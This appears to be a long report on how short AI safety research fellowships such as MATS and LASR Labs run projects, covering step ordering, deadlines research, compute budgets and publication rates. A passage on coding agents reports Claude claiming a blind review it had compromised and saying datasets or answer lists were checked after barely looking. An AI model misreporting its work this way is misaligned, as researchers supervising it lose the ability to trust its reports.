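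The rule also holds for longer projects. If two neighbouring steps are in the wrong order, swapping them reduces the expected time spent on them without changing the expected time spent on any other step. Sorting the steps by this ratio avoids having to compare every possible order, which Steinhardt warns soon becomes unmanageable, since ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of research on such problems, Ünlüyurt (2025) gives the equivalent rule as the best possible for any number of independent steps.

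This version assumes that a team only learns whether a step has failed at the end of that step. Steinhardt also considers failures that can occur at any point during a step, at a constant rate. The ratio then becomes ln(1/p)/t, which is about 0.026 per week for A and 0.92 for B, so B still comes first. The two versions can give different orders in close cases, such as Steinhardt's example of a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. If failures appear only at the end, doing the short task first saves an average of 24 minutes and doing the long one first saves 18. If they can appear at any time, the long task should go first, by a narrow margin.

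Close cases like this matter little because only a few minutes are at stake. In the fellowship example, B's ratio is 24 times A's, so even very poor estimates would put the steps in the right order. This helps because Steinhardt admits that he made up his numbers and that nobody can estimate the chances so well in practice. He is better at estimating time, with an average error of about 30% after practising with a daily log.

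### Where the rule stops working

The calculation also assumes that the steps can go in any order, that each step's success is independent of the others', and that a failed step ends the project. All three assumptions are often false in research. A fellow whose measurement fails will usually try to fix it before giving up. And if A and B both depend on the same doubtful idea, a failure in one should lower the fellow's confidence in the other. For dependent steps, Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A quick method can find an order whose expected duration is at most four times the shortest possible.

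The rule also changes when a project needs only one of several approaches to work. The team should then start with the approach that has the highest chance of *success* per week, p/t. Suppose one way of detecting lies takes a week and works with probability 0.3, and another takes three weeks and works with probability 0.6. Starting with the quick one takes 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 weeks on average, compared with 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 weeks for starting with the slow one. A fellow looking for any workable project should therefore try promising quick ideas first, although trying many ideas also makes a false positive more likely. Once the fellow has chosen a project, they should start with the steps most likely to fail quickly.

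Steinhardt estimates that sorting the steps improves efficiency by a factor of two or three, and de-risking them improves it further. Before building a full dataset, for instance, he would download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. A test run before the first step of a project saves f × t − c weeks on average, where f is the probability that the test correctly ends the project, t is the length of the first step in weeks, and c is the length of the test in weeks. De-risking is therefore most valuable before long steps. For example, a one-day test (0.2 weeks) with a 40% chance of exposing a fatal flaw saves 0.2 weeks if the step takes one week and 1.4 weeks if it takes four.

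When a later part of a project is hard to build, Steinhardt suggests a temporary version that cheats, for example by looking up the right answers. If the whole system performs badly even with the cheat, building the real part would waste time. He also runs simple existing methods early, since complicated new ones often do worse.

Miranda (2026) teaches Stanford students a simpler version called "vectoring", which means finding the biggest uncertainty in the project and reducing it first. In the example with A and B, vectoring gives the same answer as Steinhardt's rule. It can go wrong if the biggest uncertainty would take two months to resolve and resolving a smaller one could end the project tomorrow. Miranda treats reducing risk quickly as a separate skill from choosing which risk to reduce, while Steinhardt's ratio combines the two.

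A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* doubts that Steinhardt's approach suits deep learning. The commenter argues that failing to get one idea to work teaches researchers little they can use elsewhere, so they should try many different approaches until they reach one insight that generalises. Steinhardt partly agrees. A failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed before he rules anything out. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to see this within a couple of weeks. A fellow's refuting result should therefore count against the claim itself, not just against the first piece of code.

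A team can also work on several steps at once. If two LASR participants started A and B on the same day and stopped if B failed, the project would take an average of 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 weeks instead of 2.6, assuming A's rare failures appear only at its end. But it would take 3.2 person-weeks of work instead of 2.6. With a fixed end date, the time saved may be worth the extra work.

### Two weeks of exploration or five

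A fellow on Team Shard in early 2026 spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring before settling on a project. The fellow had the impression that most other teams spent up to two weeks looking at one or two projects and then started work. That is one person's view, but it fits arrangements elsewhere, such as the Megastream's trial week and LASR's opening week.

The table compares the two approaches over a 12-week main phase. Only the exploration times come from the fellow's account. The other figures are illustrative, including the three weeks for writing, which comes from the middle of Perez's range.

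| Activity | Team that commits after two weeks | Team that explores for five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Main experiments | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Checks, such as repeat runs and tests of simpler explanations | 1 week | 1 week |
| Writing | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

Three extra weeks of exploration cut the time for the main experiments in half. In a ten-week phase like the one in autumn 2026, the early team would have four weeks for them and the late team one. In practice the activities overlap, and some exploratory experiments end up in the paper, so the difference is probably smaller.

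Committing early has its own risk. Suppose the early team learns at the end of week six that its idea won't work. After setting aside four weeks for checks and writing, it has two weeks left to find and carry out a new project, which is less than the late team had for its experiments alone. Long exploration is worthwhile if it makes such a failure much less likely or leads to a much better project, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

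A MATS fellow who expects a six-month extension can explore for five weeks, show early results at the symposium and write the paper later. A LASR team would struggle to do the same because it has to submit a paper by week 13. Team Shard's approach therefore probably depends on the extension more than a 12-week plan would suggest.

### A group that kept starting again

Garrett, Chu and Johannes, three members of MATS's summer 2022 cohort, worked under John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. After three weeks, they had dropped two projects and started a third. They then wrote *How (not) to choose a research project*, which describes what happens when a group has plenty of freedom and no quick way to test its ideas.

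They began by drawing a tree of the problems that make alignment hard, and found that many branches ended in a concept nobody could define precisely, such as agency. Their first project was to develop a general method for finding such definitions, which they planned to test by asking people to define simple concepts such as roundness. After reading a book on probability theory and talking to Alex Turner, who now co-leads Team Shard, they decided the project was bad.

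The second project was an improved version of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked the group for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment. They had none, so they dropped that project too. The third project was much closer to an experiment. Reinforcement learning seems to make language models act more like agents, and the group planned to compare a model's internal numbers before and after such training.

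Ending the first two projects did not require any experiments. When the weakness is in the reasoning, the easiest test is often to explain the project to a knowledgeable person and see whether they ask a question that has no answer. The group could have done that on the second day. It also drew its tree without looking at existing research, to avoid copying other people's ideas, and later thought it should have drawn another after reading.

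The members concluded that both abandoned projects had too little contact with reality. They had also started by looking for the single most important problem in alignment, which is hard for newcomers to identify. They now preferred to list several very important problems and work on whichever one they had a clever way to learn about. Their rules included getting fast feedback, favoring experiments that yield a lot of information over those that yield a single number, and choosing projects that teach something even if the hypothesis is wrong.

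They also learned to be careful with a mentor's praise. They were excited when Wentworth called the first project "the best he's heard yet". According to a footnote written in a simple code, it was among the first projects from the cohort that he had looked at, and the others were even worse.

A commenter then objected to the third project on similar grounds, arguing that training changes a model's abilities and goals as well as any tendency to act like an agent, and that nobody had the tools to separate these changes. A member of the group replied that the group had considered further experiments to separate them, and agreed to try an easier version on a small model first. The account ends before the project produced any results, so it is unclear whether the third choice was better than the first two. The three weeks of searching would have taken up a quarter of a 12-week fellowship.

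### Does starting from what is quick lead to work that matters?

Perez calls his usual approach "bottom-up". He tries something that seems likely to work, sees what happens, and considers how important it is during the experiments or afterwards. He thinks too many newcomers spend a month or more reading about alignment first, until the criticism of every idea discourages them from trying any.

A critic commenting on the interview called this a recipe for very mediocre projects. The critic argued that someone who starts from what is quick and what other people are discussing will reliably get papers published and talked about. But in the critic's view, someone else would probably have done similar work anyway, and it would not change how people think about or build AI.

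Perez replied that anyone who dislikes his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing research agendas are fairly promising but have too few people carrying them out, so quick, competent work could double the amount of good research on one of them. He conceded that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor. He also endorsed the opposite approach of starting with the problem and reasoning backwards to the experiment. He attributed part of the disagreement to different views on whether alignment research mainly lacks ideas or people to carry them out.

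The critic based the charge of low impact on Perez's description of his method and did not review his papers, so the charge is a prediction. Perez's record is also mixed and doesn't support either side much. He counts the "sleeper agents" paper, which showed that some hidden behaviour in models can survive safety training, as work that started from the problem. Hubinger spent a week of that project just thinking about what the team should demonstrate.

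Still, the objection is a serious one for short fellowships, because a fellow who needs a public result within months has a strong reason to choose whatever will work quickly, whether or not it is important. Perez himself says that the purely bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction. His method therefore relies largely on the mentor to judge what is important, and a fellow gains little from carrying out an unimportant idea efficiently.

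The balance may also have shifted since 2024, because fellows now have AI agents write much of their experimental code. The Team Shard fellow from early 2026 could supervise two coding agents on separate experiments, but when the fellow tried four serious experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws. If running experiments has become easier, good ideas and careful checking are probably relatively scarce, which favours thinking about the problem first.

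### Which questions fit

A question suits a short project if an early test could show that it should be dropped and if its answer would be useful on its own. Measuring how existing models behave works well because a fellow can begin in a chat window on the first morning. Extending a recent paper also works well, since the method and often the code already exist. Perez recommends looking at each new generation of models and each new capability as it appears, because nobody has yet tried the obvious experiments.

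He thinks his fast style is less useful when the main uncertainty is conceptual. In AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, researchers first have to decide what a convincing result would look like. The same applies to building a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study it. More experiments won't settle such questions. A fellow can still work on them with a mentor who has already done most of the thinking, or by spending the first week on discussion instead of coding.

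Newcomers to older fields need to read more. Perez would expect someone new to attacks on image-recognition systems, for example, to spend longer reading past work, because other researchers have already done many of the easy experiments.

Projects that need months of preparation are a poor fit for a fellowship unless someone else has already done it. Perez guesses that a skilled team spent many person-months setting up the first reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. That was worth it for OpenAI, but a fellow who tried something similar would finish the main phase without a first result.

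The hardest projects to fit into a short fellowship may be those that give no signal until several parts work together. Steinhardt compares research to a search through a branching tree. If a project has three parts with ten possible versions each, a researcher who can test each part alone has 30 versions to try, while one who can test only the full combination has 1,000. At one test per working day, 30 tests take six weeks and 1,000 take about four years. A mentor can sometimes make such a project feasible by supplying two of the three parts, which leaves the fellow with ten versions of the third to test.

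## Using the end date to set the pace

Even well-scoped projects tend to run late, because code breaks and early results raise doubts that take time to check. A researcher without an end date can finish later, but a fellow has to cut the plan to finish on time. If everything takes 50% longer than expected, a 12-week plan takes 18 weeks, and a fellow who stops after 12 has done two-thirds of it. A fellow who planned to test one claim on six models would then report on four, and the paper would lose little if those were the most important ones.

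An end date also limits polishing. Researchers can nearly always improve a graph or run another check, and each improvement looks worthwhile on its own. A fellow with four days left has to decide which one matters most.

Fellows set other activities aside as the end date approaches. In winter 2023–24, MATS ran weekly discussion groups on AI strategy, and one fellow said it became much harder to give up half a day for them as deadlines got closer. More than half of the fellows wanted fewer of these discussions. Skipping them probably sped up fellows' projects, but it also meant learning less about the rest of the field.

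### Programme, milestone and conference dates

Fellows lose their stipend, housing and desk when a programme ends. That date is firmer for a LASR Labs team, which has to produce a paper by then, than for a MATS fellow who expects an extension.

The two milestones at MATS, the research plan and the closing presentation, also affect who gets that extension. Reviewers assess both without knowing whose work they are reading, so a fellow who wants to stay on has good reason to take the milestones seriously.

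Conference organisers set their submission deadlines without regard to fellowships, and a team that misses one may wait months for the next suitable conference. The winter 2026 main phase at MATS ended in March, and many fellows submitted papers to NeurIPS afterwards, including the Team Shard fellow whose account of early 2026 appears in earlier sections. These fellows needed a result they could present by the symposium and a finished paper by the NeurIPS deadline.

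### Experiments with interim deadlines

The best-known evidence that interim deadlines help is Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In their first study, 99 professionals on a semester-long course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day they were late. They gained nothing by choosing early dates, since the instructor gave no feedback until the end of the course, but only 27% chose the last day for all three papers.

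The section with fixed deadlines averaged 88.8 on the papers, compared with 85.7 for the other section, and 86 on a final project, compared with 77. But the experimenters assigned whole sections to the two conditions, so some other difference between the sections could explain the higher grades.

For their second study, they randomly assigned 60 students to three groups. Each student had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost $1 for every day they were late. On average, students who had to submit one text a week found almost twice as many errors as those with a single deadline at the end, according to the working paper of the same name (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001).

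*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 students and did not find this effect. Hyndman and Bisin doubled the payments, moved the work online and registered their hypotheses in advance. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or earnings. A nearly identical run in 2024, with 120 students, gave almost the same results. The journal version (2026) appeared in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original study.

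Fewer than half of the students in the replication submitted all three texts, while the original paper mentions no dropouts. Hyndman and Bisin also point out that the original payments are inconsistent. According to the working paper, students with a single deadline found about 70 errors on average, worth $7, and were 12 days late in total, which should have cost them $12. Ariely told Hyndman and Bisin that, as far as he remembered, the experimenters never had to deal with participants losing money. The replication was large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one, but could have missed a small one.

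Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found signs that interim deadlines can do harm. They gave 197 students two weeks to alphabetise three long lists of words, and paid $15 for each list finished by its deadline. They also summarise an experiment by Burger and colleagues (2011), who offered students $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Some of those students also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

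| Experiment | Measure | Final deadline only | Imposed interim deadlines | Self-chosen deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, proofreading | Errors found, out of 300 | 70 | 136 | 104 |
| Hyndman and Bisin, replication | Errors found, out of 300 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Bisin and Hyndman, word lists | Lists completed | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |
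| Burger and colleagues, study hours | Students who logged all 75 hours | Over 60% | About 40% | Not tested |

The word-list experiment suggests why interim deadlines might hurt. Many students started shortly before a deadline, made a mistake and ran out of time to correct it. Those who gave up on one list rarely tried the next. By the deadlines for the first two lists, students with imposed interim deadlines had completed at least as many lists as students without them. But the students without them kept finishing lists after those dates and completed more overall.

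An interim deadline for a research plan or a talk is less likely to do this kind of damage, because a fellow can present unfinished work and keep working on it. The results are more worrying for a programme that requires a finished piece of research by an interim date.

Everyone in these experiments had a final deadline, so the experiments test the effect of adding earlier ones but can't show whether people do better with an end date than with none. Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk (2017) found in a field experiment that patients given fairly tight deadlines acted earlier and more often than patients given no deadline. They attribute this to limited memory and attention, which would make a deadline most useful for something people might otherwise forget, and a fellow is unlikely to forget a full-time project.

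### When a science funder dropped its deadlines

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried removing proposal deadlines for researchers, starting in one section of its geosciences directorate. According to NSF's *Removal of deadlines for program solicitations within the Surface Earth Processes Section*, researchers could submit proposals at any time from 16 April 2015.

Four grant programmes that had two deadlines a year eliminated them. *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), a blog post quoting the journal *Science*, reports that the programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the 11 months after the change. Marginal Revolution's *The rationality of researchers* (2016) quotes this as a 59% fall, but that figure compares 12 months with 11. The monthly rate fell by 56%, from 67 proposals to about 30.

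The large fall doesn't show that researchers got less done. The section held its last round with deadlines in January 2015, so many people with a proposal ready had probably just sent it in. Others may have postponed theirs by a few months. The economist Blattman, in *How can the National Science Foundation cope with an exploding number of grant proposals?*, suggested that the fall might be temporary for this reason. Some of the missing proposals may also have been hurried ones with little chance of funding. Fewer of those would be good for science, and NSF wanted fewer proposals to review.

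*NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reports that NSF's whole biology directorate dropped its deadlines in 2018. That August, the directorate also limited each scientist to one proposal a year as a lead or co-lead investigator. *NSF Reverses Policy Limiting Grant Proposal Submissions* (Taylor, 2018) reports that the directorate withdrew the limit in November. Scientists may have held back proposals because of the limit, which makes the early effect of removing deadlines hard to isolate.

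### Why research is different

Proofreading and sorting words are dull tasks with a known method, and students fitted them around their courses, so the main risk was that students would start late or not at all. A fellow works full-time on a project they usually want to do, and a mentor asks about it every week. Fellows are more likely to lose time by working hard on the wrong experiment, which a deadline does not prevent.

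The students also couldn't change the task. A fellow who is running late can drop two models or a whole research question. Cutting the project down like this may be the most useful thing an end date makes people do, but none of these experiments tested it. A grant proposal is closer to research, but it only describes planned work, so researchers can write one without getting any experiment to work.

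The experiments therefore give little reason to expect much from extra interim deadlines. The NSF figures suggest that researchers submit more when they have a date to meet, but neither the figures nor the experiments show that a fixed end date leads to faster or better research. A direct test would give similar fellows the same money and mentors, set a 12-week limit for half of them, let the rest take as long as they needed, and compare the results a year later. No fellowship seems to have tried this.

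### Do milestones help?

The closest thing to a measurement is MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, one of the unsigned analyses from May 2026. It compares reviewers' scores for each research plan (called an SRP or FRP) with mentors' ratings of the same fellows and with the fellows' later publications. The figures are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

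| Cohort | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In groups of this size, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.2, so only the first cohort shows a hint of a link with mentors' ratings. Two of the six correlations with publications are negative and all are close to zero, though the analysis describes them as "generally positive". The winter 2026 figures are also too early to mean much, because that cohort had finished its main phase only a month or two before.

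One reason may be that reviewers and mentors look for different things. In winter 2023–24, a plan could earn 60 of its 100 points for explaining the danger from AI and how the research would reduce it, and only 40 for the planned work. A fellow could explain the danger well and still choose an experiment that failed. MATS has changed its scoring since then, but the analysis suggests the newer plans may have the same problem.

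These correlations do not show whether writing a plan helps, because every fellow had to write one and there is no comparison group. Even if writing a plan saved each fellow a week, the scores could still be unrelated to later outcomes. MATS recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" to make fellows think their project through by a certain date. That is plausible, but the analysis contains no evidence for it. The results do give MATS a reason to be careful about using plan scores to decide who gets an extension.

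Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort had to find their own money for the extension, and many reused parts of their plans in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk. The fund supported 30 of the 42 who applied. MATS now arranges extension funding itself, so fellows have less need to use their plans this way.

Milestones also take time. In the MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, one person complained that writing a proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took "quite a bit of time away from research". If the two took a week, that would be a twelfth of a 12-week phase. Some of that work isn't wasted, since a fellow can reuse much of the text about the claim and planned experiments in the paper. MATS could find out more by asking some streams for a one-page plan in week three and others for the full version in week six.

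### Long hours and fewer chores

Besides an end date, MATS gives fellows free meals, housing near the office and a large computing budget. Of the 72 alumni who answered the MATS survey, 10% said the programme had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. These are the alumni's own guesses, and they cover the effect of everything the programme provided, not just the end date.

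Long hours explain some of the speed. The Team Shard fellow usually worked from about 9 a.m. until 11 p.m. or midnight, with breaks. The fellow thought most others worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more hours at weekends, which comes to at least 52 hours a week, but later noted that most of the people they had since asked disagreed and thought the fellow had worked more than average. In winter 2023–24, 44 of 56 fellows said their work-life balance was about right, eight said they worked too much, and four said they hadn't worked enough.

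A fellow who does keep up 60 hours a week for 12 weeks works 720 hours, as much as someone working 40 hours a week for 18 weeks. The resulting paper seems to have taken under three months but represents more than four months of ordinary work.

MATS makes these hours easier by taking care of meals and logistics. In early 2026 it gave fellows $25 each for lunch and dinner, which they ordered for delivery. The Team Shard fellow would have cooked to save money if given the choice, but thought that not having the choice made everyone more productive. An operations team handled requests such as swapping a monitor or refilling a printer's ink. One alumnus of an earlier programme called it "amazing" to spend two months without having to think about food or logistics.

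The Team Shard fellow also advises against applying for jobs during the main phase. The fellow estimates that applications and interview preparation would take at least a day a week, or about 12 of the 60 working days. Fellows can put off the job search more easily if they will have a funded extension afterwards. Someone whose money runs out on the last day may have to start looking in week eight, when the paper needs the most work.

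### What research managers add

Research managers help fellows keep to their dates, and MATS has tried to measure how much. After the ten-week winter 2023–24 phase, the median fellow estimated that they accomplished 10% more because of research management, and the average estimate was 14%. MATS also asked how many extra productive hours fellows gained from meetings with their research managers, which it considered a very similar question. The median answer was ten hours, only a quarter of the 40 hours that a 10% gain would mean over ten 40-hour weeks.

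The two answers might both be right if managers mostly helped people spend their time on better things. Or fellows may have found the questions hard and guessed. The difference matters because managers' time costs money. A manager who spends an hour and a half a week on each fellow, as one did in London in 2025, spends 15 hours per fellow over ten weeks. A gain of 40 hours would easily justify that, but a gain of ten might not, unless the mentor also saved time. The median mentor in winter 2023–24 reported gaining four productive hours.

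Some mentors valued the help much more than one would expect from these hours. Ethan Perez tried the arrangement with MATS in autumn 2023. Every week, a manager asked each of his fellows how the project was going and what was holding it up, then sent Perez notes. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins, and he wished he had started sooner. Fellows are sometimes reluctant to admit problems to a mentor who will help decide whether they get an extension, so a manager may hear about a delay before the mentor does.

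One experienced fellow who worked alone said they didn't need a manager to stay on track. The median fellow would have accepted a $1,000 grant in place of meetings with a manager, and the median mentor would have accepted $3,000. Of the 56 fellows surveyed, 92% had met a manager at least once, so MATS could not compare them with a similar group who had not.

### Turning money into faster experiments

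The Team Shard fellow had never used a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI experiments, before coming to MATS. At first the fellow started experiments at midnight and read the results in the morning. Then the fellow realised that running 32 GPUs for 30 minutes uses the same amount of computing as running two GPUs for eight hours:

32 × 0.5 = 2 × 8 = 16 GPU-hours

At a fixed hourly price, the cost is also the same, but the results arrive seven and a half hours sooner. If an experiment needs five attempts before it works, with an hour and a half of thinking after each, it takes a working week with overnight runs but ten hours with half-hour runs.

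This works best when an experiment consists of many separate runs, such as the same training repeated with 32 different settings. One long run is harder to speed up this way. The fellow also had to wait an extra two to six minutes for a GPU to start, which raises the cost of a half-hour run by up to a fifth. The rental company didn't always have enough GPUs free.

Failed attempts also cost money. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per fellow for compute in early 2026, and the fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. A few people who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Before MATS, the fellow expected to be able to fund such research from a salary, but no longer thinks so. An independent researcher with the same end date but no compute budget would probably have to go back to waiting overnight.

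### More agents than one person can check

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, removed another delay. In early 2026, the Team Shard fellow used Anthropic's Claude for all coding and found it very fast. The fellow settled on running two agents on separate experiments, sometimes adding a third or fourth to draw graphs or collect data. The four simultaneous experiments described earlier were flawed because the fellow could not remember every design well enough to supervise the agents.

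The agents made mistakes that were easy to miss. They reported that a dataset was good after hardly looking at it, or searched for a few likely words without reading the responses. When the fellow asked for a blind review, in which a second agent must work out what behaviour a dataset shows, Claude often named the behaviour in the file name and then reported that it had carried out a blind review. When the fellow asked it to check a long list of answers, it often looked at fewer than one in ten.

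If an agent writes the code, the fellow's time for designing and checking experiments limits how many they can run. A fellow who needs three hours of concentration per experiment can supervise only two in six hours, however many agents are available. Supervising four in the same six hours halves the time for each, so the fellow checks them less carefully. They may then have to repeat the experiments, a risk that can be easy to overlook with three weeks left.

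The fellow warned that these details would go out of date quickly, and newer agents may well make fewer such mistakes. A fellow could then supervise more experiments, but would still need to understand what each one is supposed to show, which they have to explain in the paper anyway.

### Can the pace last?

The Team Shard fellow found the long hours "surprisingly sustainable" and gave much of the credit to MATS for removing other demands, though this is only one person's experience over three months. Some mentors, especially those from Anthropic, seemed to work with the same intensity all the time. The fellow called this "war mode" and noticed it left people less interested in almost everything else, including old friends.

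Readers of the account disagreed about whether anyone could live like this for long, though none of them offered data. One doubted it was sustainable for years and worried that people in this state would find it hard to ask whether they were working on the right thing. Another replied that many scientists work this hard happily, and that burnout comes from guilt or social pressure rather than from the hours. A third thought exhaustion was a danger whatever the motive.

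It would be risky to plan a longer project as if the main-phase pace will continue. A fellow who works 60 hours a week for 12 weeks and then drops to 40 will get a third less done each week during the extension, even with the same mentor and equipment. After the main phase, the Team Shard fellow went home to Cape Town for some stability while finishing the NeurIPS paper, and described the extension as a chance to slow down a bit and find a good job.

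## Finishing the paper, and how often that happens

By the end of the main phase, a fellow usually has some results, slides from the closing symposium and perhaps part of a draft. They can post the work online, submit it to a workshop or a main conference, continue it in an extension, or stop working on it.

A fellow can combine several of these. The large machine-learning conferences allow preprints before or during review, and most of their workshops let authors submit the same work to a main conference later. The table gives likely dates for a MATS fellow whose main phase ended on 4 December 2026. The conference dates are estimates based on recent years and may be off by a week or two.

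| Choice | Submission or start | Decision or result |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Mid-December | Online the same day |
| Preprint | Early January, after two to four weeks of writing | Online within days, unless moderators delay it |
| ICLR workshop | Around the start of February | Around the start of March |
| ICML main conference | Late January | Around the start of May |
| NeurIPS main conference | May | Late September |
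| Extension | Mid-December | Ends between June and December 2027 |

A blog post is the quickest way to publish. Much of the discussion of AI safety research takes place on the forum LessWrong, where a post can get comments from experienced researchers within days. A post suits a single interesting experiment or an idea that failed. But nobody has to check a post before it appears, and employers outside the field may not give it much weight.

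The ICML deadline comes about eight weeks after the main phase ends, which is enough time for a fellow who already has the main results. NeurIPS leaves five months for more experiments, but its decision arrives about a year after the fellow started, on 28 September. A fellow who applies for jobs in the spring would have to list the paper as under review.

Many papers also need more than one attempt, since NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions. An ICML rejection usually arrives just before the NeurIPS deadline, and a NeurIPS rejection around the time of the ICLR deadline. If a paper has a 25% chance each time, its chance of being accepted within three rounds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, and the three rounds take about a year. This assumes the odds stay constant, though reviewers' comments often improve a paper, and papers that have already been rejected are probably weaker than average.

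Some cohorts finish closer to a deadline. MATS's winter 2027 main phase ends in mid-April and LASR Labs' winter programme ends on 9 April, both roughly a month before the usual NeurIPS submission deadline. According to MATS, its extension typically starts about two weeks after the main phase, so a fellow who gets in has funding for the last weeks before the deadline. A LASR team that wants to improve its paper for NeurIPS after the programme ends has to do so in its own time.

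Some fellows stop because they have a job or a doctorate to go to, and others because their idea didn't work. Even a failed project may be worth a week of writing up, because other fellows may try something similar. New MATS fellows once extended an earlier fellow's research without having met that person, and MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

### What arXiv's limit means for mentors

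Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month and three awaiting a decision. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the monthly limit as a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle authors who use AI tools to write papers faster. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and rose to a record 42,152 in October, after the limit began (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

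The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, so a mentor can co-author any number of papers that others submit. According to a summary of the rules on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), papers in all subjects count together, and rejected submissions count too. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

Fellows in a cohort tend to finish at about the same time, so a mentor who submits all their papers could run into the limit of two per calendar month. A mentor with eight fellows in four pairs, as Nanda has, would need two months, or four if each fellow had a separate project. There is no delay if the first author of each paper submits it, so a mentor with many fellows should let them submit and save the monthly slots for other work.

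Gault (2026) reports that since January 2026 new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. A mentor who already posts there can probably provide the endorsement, but a fellow should ask before the last week. According to its help page *Availability of submissions*, arXiv assigns a paper's identifier only when it announces the paper, so a fellow can't put the link in a job application before then.

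Moderation may cause more trouble than the limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says good papers can wait days or weeks because moderators spend so much time on bad ones. arXiv complains in particular about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several papers. A fellowship paper that tests one behaviour in two models is narrow by design, so its introduction needs to explain why the answer matters. Splitting a 12-week project into two short papers looks like a bad idea.

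Some fellows can't use arXiv in the usual way, because in late 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers, which are common products of policy research. In May 2026 arXiv also said it would ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-written papers. This gives fellows another reason to check every line of a methods section that a coding agent drafted.

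### What fellows did with four more months

MATS has studied one extension in detail, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 after a ten-week main phase and was shorter than the current ones. Fifty fellows applied and 36 got in. MATS reports that almost all of them wanted to stay because they were excited to continue their research. They generally felt they had only started to build momentum in the ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. Many said the extension is often the only part of the programme in which fellows produce work that outsiders can read and judge. One fellow, Sara Price, called it "actually the most valuable part of MATS".

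These comments are the most direct evidence that a main phase is often too short for a paper. But they come only from people who chose to stay, and a fellow who had finished a paper in ten weeks had less reason to apply.

MATS gave the extension little formal structure, and conference deadlines partly took its place. The NeurIPS deadline on 22 May came about seven weeks after the extension began, and the deadline for an ICML workshop on interpretability came a week later. Mentors usually had less contact with fellows than before, and fellows benefited more from their research managers. Some fellows felt isolated. About a third of fellows said they had done less than they hoped, about a third said they had done roughly as much, and about a third said they had done more.

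Around 75% of the fellows published their research in some form, which would be 27 of the 36. MATS counted blog posts and code as well as papers.

It is less clear how many people published a peer-reviewed paper, because MATS describes the same figure in two ways. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of those who published had work accepted to a conference, or about 15 people. Further down, it says that around 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper, or about 21 people. The share of the cohort with a reviewed paper is therefore about 43% or about 57%. No whole number of people out of the 27 who published or the 36 in the cohort comes to 57%, so MATS may have calculated the figure from some other group.

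The samples were small. Sixteen fellows, most from the London office, answered a survey near the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months after it. MATS also interviewed its own staff, and it doesn't say which of these groups the 75% comes from. If the figure describes only the 18 in the follow-up, and none of the other 18 fellows had published, the true rate would be about 38%. That is an extreme case, and later records suggest that 75% was roughly right.

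### Publication counts up to May 2026

Those records appear in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another of the unsigned analyses from May 2026. MATS tracks its alumni's papers and lists each person under the last phase they took part in. For example, cohort 8.0 contains people who left after the summer 2025 main phase, and 8.1 contains those who went on to the extension. The table shows how many people in each group had at least one publication, and the last column adds the two groups together.

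| Cohort | Last phase was the main phase (.0) | Extended (.1) | All fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
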